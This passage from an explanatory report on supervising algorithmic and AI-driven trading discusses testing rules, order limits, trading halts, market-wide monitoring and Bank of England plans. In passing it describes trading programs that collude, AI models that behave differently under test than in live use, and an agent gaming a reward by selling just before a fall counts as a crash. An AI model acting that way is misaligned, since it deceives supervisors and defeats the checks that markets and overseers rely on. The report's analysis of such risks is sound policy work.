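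Testing was less consistent. Some firms ran simulations often, not just after material changes, and quickly added new market crises to their test data. Others used simple simulations that covered few scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed the product. Some firms considered the risk of market abuse mainly after trading instead of during testing.

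Most of the firms had a clear definition of a material change, although some had not written one down. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as immaterial, which is a useful safeguard against the drift in Kestrel's order size. The published findings don't mention retraining or the accumulation of small changes. They also rarely give the number of firms with each weakness, and ten firms are too few to represent the industry. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to an information request, disclosed that two of the ten had to give formal assurances that they would make progress.

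The main American rule, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010, takes a different approach. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves, to have controls that stop mistaken orders and orders that would exceed credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

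The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, but it does not list changes that require a new test. The SEC used this broad standard to criticize Knight for having no procedure to check new code or to retest Power Peg after moving its counter. A broad standard can cover new technology without an amendment, but a firm may learn what the standard requires only after an accident.

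Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The Citigroup case was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Both of these first public penalties came after large losses. Supervisors can correct firms privately, so the record doesn't show how many accidents supervisors prevented. But the PRA's repeated warnings to Citigroup show that private criticism isn't always enough.

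### Are limits on orders enough?

One view is that existing rules already suit learning algorithms, because a limit on orders works the same way whatever produced them. If Kestrel may not buy more than 1,000 shares at once, that limit applies whether a mistaken order came from a tired trader, a faulty server or a neural network. FESE (2021), the federation of European exchanges, argued that the MiFID II framework had proved efficient and that any changes should be limited and targeted. Its members run the exchanges that these rules affect, and it wrote before firms had LLM agents.

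The Knight and Citigroup accidents support this view, since neither involved a program that learned, and simple automatic limits would have prevented most of the harm. ESMA also builds on the existing rules by asking firms to consider AI in their annual assessments. It asks them to set their pre-trade limits for the full range of possible AI signals too, because a conventional algorithm may act on such a signal without anyone checking it.

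Limits are much less useful against harm done through ordinary orders. A maximum order size cannot detect a program that trades too little, as the colluding programs in the previous section did. The speculators that created bubbles for trend followers could also have stayed within normal limits, because the harm came from the timing of their trades.

Tests before deployment can miss such behaviour too. A program cannot collude if it is tested alone or against opponents that choose at random. A firm could repeat Dou and colleagues' test for learned punishment with two copies of its own program, but not with a competitor's program, which is secret.

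The rules also assume that a firm causes the changes that matter. Suppose Kestrel's owner leaves it unchanged for a year, while a rival learns to exploit its inventory rule. Kestrel will trade differently and lose money, but its owner has not modified it, so ESMA's definition of a material change does not apply. ESMA does expect firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions, but that covers the limits on Kestrel's orders and not necessarily its strategy.

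Limits can make a crisis worse if many firms reach them at once, as happened with automatic pauses in the flash crash of 2010. A supervisor who checked each firm separately might have approved all of those pauses, which is a reason to add market-wide safeguards.

Hard limits are therefore the best protection against sudden, very large mistakes, and firms should have them whether or not their algorithms learn. For learned behaviour, a better trigger for new tests would be a change in how the algorithm trades, whatever the cause. Kestrel's owner could measure its order sizes, cancellations and losses to each counterparty while it was working well, and investigate when any of them moved outside its usual range. This would catch both the rival's exploitation and the slow growth in order size. It would miss a program that had already learned to collude when the measurements began, because its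 restraint would look normal.

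## How could a whole population of algorithms be supervised?

Tests inside one firm cannot show what happens when many firms act at once. Suppose 20 funds each own $200 million of the same share, and $500 million of it is traded on a normal day. Each fund assumes it can sell up to a tenth of the normal volume, or $50 million a day, without moving the price much, so it expects to sell its whole holding in four days. If all 20 start selling together, they offer $1 billion a day, twice the normal volume. To keep their combined sales to a tenth of normal volume, they would need 80 days.

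Each fund has done its test properly, but the other 19 keep their positions secret, so somebody would have to watch the whole group. The Bank of England warned more generally in April 2025 that the collective behaviour of firms can threaten the financial system even if supervisors manage the risks at each one well.

### A census of strategies

In *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a 2011 Foresight review commissioned by the UK government, Farmer and Spyros Skouras proposed that regulators measure markets as ecologists measure a habitat. They argued that computers had made this easier, because each algorithm does a narrow job systematically and so is easier to classify than a human trader, who can do a bit of everything.

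They wanted the measurements to provide real-time warnings of a crisis, evidence for rules on stability and competition, and data for large simulations of the market. They also discussed leverage, crowded trades and the diversity of strategies as possible concerns for regulators.

As a start, they sorted algorithms into execution programs, investment strategies such as statistical arbitrage, high-frequency strategies and market makers. The mix matters because many execution programs do little to check whether a price is right. They follow the recent price or volume and rely on other traders to keep prices sensible. If execution programs came to dominate a market, other traders would no longer keep prices sensible, even though the total amount of algorithmic trading might look the same as before.

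Broad categories can also group together strategies with different effects. High-frequency trading, as Foresight points out, includes strategies that help markets and others that harm them. A useful census would therefore have to count snipers and market makers separately, and record how much capital and borrowing each used.

### What can regulators already see?

Part of this census now exists. Under MiFID II, which has applied since 2018, firms must label the orders that their algorithms send to European exchanges. The label identifies the algorithm that made the investment decision, the one that carried it out, or both. Another field shows whether the order was part of a market-making strategy. Exchanges keep the records for five years and must give them to regulators on request.

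If Kestrel trades in Frankfurt, a regulator can collect all its orders and may be able to work out its inventory rule. But the label doesn't describe the strategy, and each firm chooses its own, so two firms that bought the same program would give it unrelated labels. The label also doesn't show which language model an agent uses or what the firm holds in another country.

Regulators can get around some of these gaps by classifying traders by their behaviour. Shawn Mankad, George Michailidis and Andrei Kirilenko did this in 2013 with regulatory records of trading in E-mini futures. Their program sorted accounts into five groups, including high-frequency traders, market makers and fundamental traders, and found that the mix changed with volatility. Their study is close to what Farmer and Skouras had in mind, but it covered a single contract and used past data.

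After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC ordered a Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders in shares and options across all US exchanges and links them to accounts, but brokers have until the next morning to report. Since 2023, Chinese stock exchanges have required program traders to report details including their type of strategy and how much they borrow. That comes closer to a register of strategies, although it depends on firms reporting accurately.

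Leverage is easier to track than strategy, but the figures often arrive late. Large American hedge fund managers report their funds' borrowing to the SEC each quarter, up to 60 days after it ends. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a significant rise in hedge funds' leverage in equity markets and the resulting risks to prime brokers, the banks that lend to the funds.

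In November, the Bank of England's next *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds in many government bond markets were using high leverage to pursue similar strategies. Some of them cut their positions, which helped push up French bond yields but had little effect on UK government bonds. The Bank based the French finding on information it gathers from people in the market. Supervisors can therefore see crowding to some extent, but mostly among funds and after the fact. They still lack the live map of algorithms that Farmer and Skouras proposed.

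### The Bank of England's plans in 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, and called for stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She described two kinds of work, neither of which tests individual firms' trading agents. One is a set of scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, which will inform the Bank's wider stress tests. The other is a simulation, with foreign partners, of when AI trading agents herd, meaning that they make the same trades at the same time.

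The letter also reported the Bank's Financial Policy Committee's judgement that, on the available evidence, financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. This weakens the case for urgent new rules, but the committee added that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

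*Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes the simulation, an artificial market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are LLM agents. The Bank and Germany's Bundesbank are building it with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They will compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information, divide their money among assets and respond to constraints. According to a BIS outline, they will also look for causes of correlated behaviour, see whether stress amplifies it, and explore ways to reduce it.

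Logos was still under way in June, and the BIS had announced no results. The project's results could provide useful evidence on whether herding comes from shared models or shared instructions. If agents built on one model traded alike only when they also had the same instructions, forcing firms to use different suppliers would do little to reduce herding. Logos studies how managers allocate portfolios, so it will probably provide less evidence about events that last milliseconds.

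On 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked in *Agents of change* whether markets need safeguards that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She compared them to kill switches and to circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves. She also suggested that a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the financial system, could help central banks anticipate how a crisis might spread.

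In her speech, Breeden suggested that research could explore the market-wide switch, but she didn't propose a rule, a threshold or a date for it. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* treats the speech as a possible shift in policy. There is some reason to read it that way, because she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do. She also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

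The November report strengthened the warnings but didn't reverse the April judgement. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be limited, which is a slightly different claim from April's "not a systemic risk". It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

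International guidance still concentrates on individual firms. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes 12 practices that the Financial Stability Board, a body of regulators and central banks from the largest economies, published in October. Four cover how a firm governs AI, and eight cover how it manages AI risks. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) described the June draft as non-binding. A bank could follow all 12 practices and still hold the same positions as its rivals.

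### Comparing the tools

Supervisors could combine several tools, which differ greatly in speed and in how easily traders could get around them:

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | What it could reveal or stop | Speed | How traders might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint stress simulations | Research and occasional exercises | Harmful group reactions to a chosen shock | Months | Behave more cautiously in the test than in the market |
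| Concentration monitoring | Partly in force | Similar positions and high borrowing | Days to months | Spread positions among lenders, countries and contracts |
| Near-miss reporting | UK extension to AI announced | Faults that caused little or no visible harm | Days or longer | Define a near miss narrowly |
| Trading halts | In force for price moves; an AI switch is only an idea | Extreme price moves, whatever the cause | Seconds or less | Trade before the halt, or somewhere else |
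| Limits on shared suppliers | Some oversight in force; caps are only an idea | Dependence on one model or service | Months to years | Choose different suppliers with similar models |

The Bank has already run one large joint simulation, though not of algorithms. In 2023 and 2024 it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock. It then told them how the others' responses would affect the market and asked again. The second round can expose conflicting plans, such as several funds expecting to borrow from a bank that intends to lend less. The exercise took well over a year and relied on what people said they would do.

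A supervisor could test algorithms the same way by having firms connect their real programs to a simulated market. This would work better than asking managers to predict what the programs would do, but it would give firms a reason to submit a calmer version or to train programs to perform well in the test. Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A supervisor could check for such differences by comparing a program's orders in the simulation with its labelled orders in the live market on a similar day.

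Supervisors need data from many firms to monitor concentration because no single lender sees the total. Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm, built up large bets on the same few shares through several banks. Each bank knew its own exposure but not how much Archegos had with the others, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in March 2021. Archegos was not an algorithmic trader, but a group of similar algorithms could also build up a concentrated position that no single lender sees in full, even if none of the firms running them is large.

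Reports of near misses are useful because serious accidents are rare. Knight's smaller accident in 2011 could have warned other brokers as well as Knight itself. According to Legal 500, the FCA said in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms may be reluctant to report mistakes to a regulator that can fine them. US aviation reduced this problem by having NASA, rather than the agency that punishes pilots, collect confidential reports, and by offering some protection from penalties.

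Near-miss reports will still overlook crowding if each program works as intended, since no firm will think anything went wrong.

Oversight of suppliers mostly addresses the separate risk that a service stops working. In November 2025 EU regulators named 19 technology companies as critical to finance, which placed them under direct oversight. The UK has a similar regime but had designated nobody by April 2026. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to warn firms against relying on one provider. A backup supplier helps a firm keep trading in an outage, but it does nothing to prevent correlated trades if both suppliers' models respond to a headline in the same way.

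A cap on any one model's share of the market would address correlation more directly, but some firms would have to use a worse model. The cap would also be hard to enforce, because a supplier could sell several versions of the same model under different names.

### Trading halts and the rush to beat them

Halts are the only tool in the table that works fast enough to act during an algorithmic crisis. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% during the day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. On 6 May 2010 the index fell by about 8.6%, which was too little to trigger a halt under the older 10% threshold but would have been enough under the current one. European exchanges mainly pause trading in individual securities.

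A trading halt gives people time to check for errors and gives buyers time to arrive, as CME's five-second pause did in the flash crash. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

One example is a rule China introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5%, and within about seven minutes of trading restarting it was down 7%. On 7 January the fall from 5% to 7% took only a minute or two after the restart, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after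 the first halt had good reason to sell at once. But China's currency was also falling that week, so the rule can't explain all the selling.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models a market in which optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. As the index approaches the threshold for a trading halt, these investors risk being stuck with that debt while the market is closed, so they sell early. Prices then depend more on pessimists, volatility rises, and the index moves closer to the threshold.

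American evidence is more reassuring. Trading halted across the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found little sign of a magnet effect. Exchanges and brokers had an interest in that conclusion, but the wider gap between the American thresholds makes it plausible. Fast algorithms could still change the result, since they can continuously estimate the chance of a halt and react within milliseconds.

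Making the trigger less predictable might reduce the rush. Foresight describes how the London Stock Exchange ended its closing auction at a random moment in a 30-second window, so nobody could plan to be last. A halt with a partly random threshold would work in a similar way, but it would also make planning harder for firms that need to know when they can hedge.

Halts can remove liquidity too. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A market maker in a fund needs to know what the fund's holdings are worth, and can't know this while some of them aren't trading. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

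It would also be hard to decide which orders a kill switch for AI alone should stop. European labels identify algorithms but don't show whether they use AI. A firm could escape the switch by having an LLM agent send its signals to a simple program with fixed rules. If the switch did work, it could stop a market maker that had just bought shares from hedging them. A person operating it might have limited Knight's losses in 2012, but would have been too slow for the worst seconds of the flash crash. Automatic halts based on prices are the better choice for now because they don't require a definition of AI.

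### How rules select strategies

Farmer and Skouras treat rules as part of the market's ecology. A rule makes some strategies unprofitable and creates openings for others, and traders exploit those openings as they would any others.

Europe's limits on dark trading, which took effect under MiFID II in 2018, are a well-documented case. Dark pools match buyers and sellers without showing their orders in advance, which helps an investor hide a large trade. If one dark pool handled more than 4% of all EU trading in a share over the previous year, that pool had to stop trading the share for six months. If dark pools together handled more than 8%, they all had to stop. Lawmakers hoped that the trades would move to exchanges with visible order books.

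The first suspensions, in March 2018, covered hundreds of shares. *Quasi-Dark Trading* (2019), by Thomas Johann, Talis Putniņš, Satchit Sagade and Christian Westheide, found that little of the volume returned to visible order books. Much of it went to banks' internal systems and to periodic auctions, which closely resemble the frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed. Liquidity hardly changed. Execution algorithms that could find the new venues kept their access to hidden trading, and the venues gained business from a rule meant to help their competitors. The EU has since replaced the two limits with a single one, and the UK has dropped them.

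Breeden's suggestion that AI agents could pursue public policy objectives as well as profit faces the same pressure. A firm might train its agent on this reward:

reward = profit − k × (selling during a market fall)

The constant k sets how much profit the agent gives up to avoid making a crash worse. If this costs a firm $1 million a year and its rivals set k to zero, the firm reports lower profits and attracts less capital. The rule would have to bind every firm to survive this competition. Even then, an agent could learn to sell just before the fall was large enough to count as a crash.

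Supervisors can't prevent algorithms from adapting to a rule, but they can plan for it. Before a rule takes effect, they could let simulated traders search for ways around it, as Kestrel's engineers might evolve rivals to look for weaknesses. Afterwards, they should measure the harm the rule was meant to reduce, not just the activity it restricts. In the dark trading example, the volume in dark pools alone would have made the policy look like a success.

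### Is it worth the trouble?

A warning system for rare events will produce mostly false alarms, even if it is quite accurate. Suppose a crisis is building on one trading day in 1,000, and a system detects 90% of such days but also raises an alarm on 2% of normal ones. Over 1,000 days, it would average about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. An alarm like that might justify a telephone call to a few large funds, but it would not justify closing a market.

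Cost and secrecy are also serious objections. The US audit trail has cost well over $100 million a year to run. In 2025, after complaints about privacy and security, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the audit trail. The CFTC proposed in 2015 that trading firms keep their source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. A database of every firm's strategies would be even more attractive to thieves and rivals, and if it leaked, others could copy the strategies and cause crowding.

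These objections apply much less to position and borrowing data than to source code. A supervisor doesn't need to know why 20 funds own the same share to see that they can't all sell it in four days. The supervisor could also publish the funds' total holding without naming them, which would let each fund correct its own estimate. But some funds might react to a high total by selling immediately, so it might be safer to publish after a delay or to speak to the funds privately.

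The Bank's April judgement is a good argument against building an AI kill switch now, but a weaker one against measuring crowding and leverage, because the losses of 2007 and the flash crash of 2010 happened without advanced AI. Measuring them early would also give supervisors a record of how much firms' trades resembled each other before AI agents became common. Without that record, supervisors would struggle to tell later whether the agents had made firms' trades more alike.
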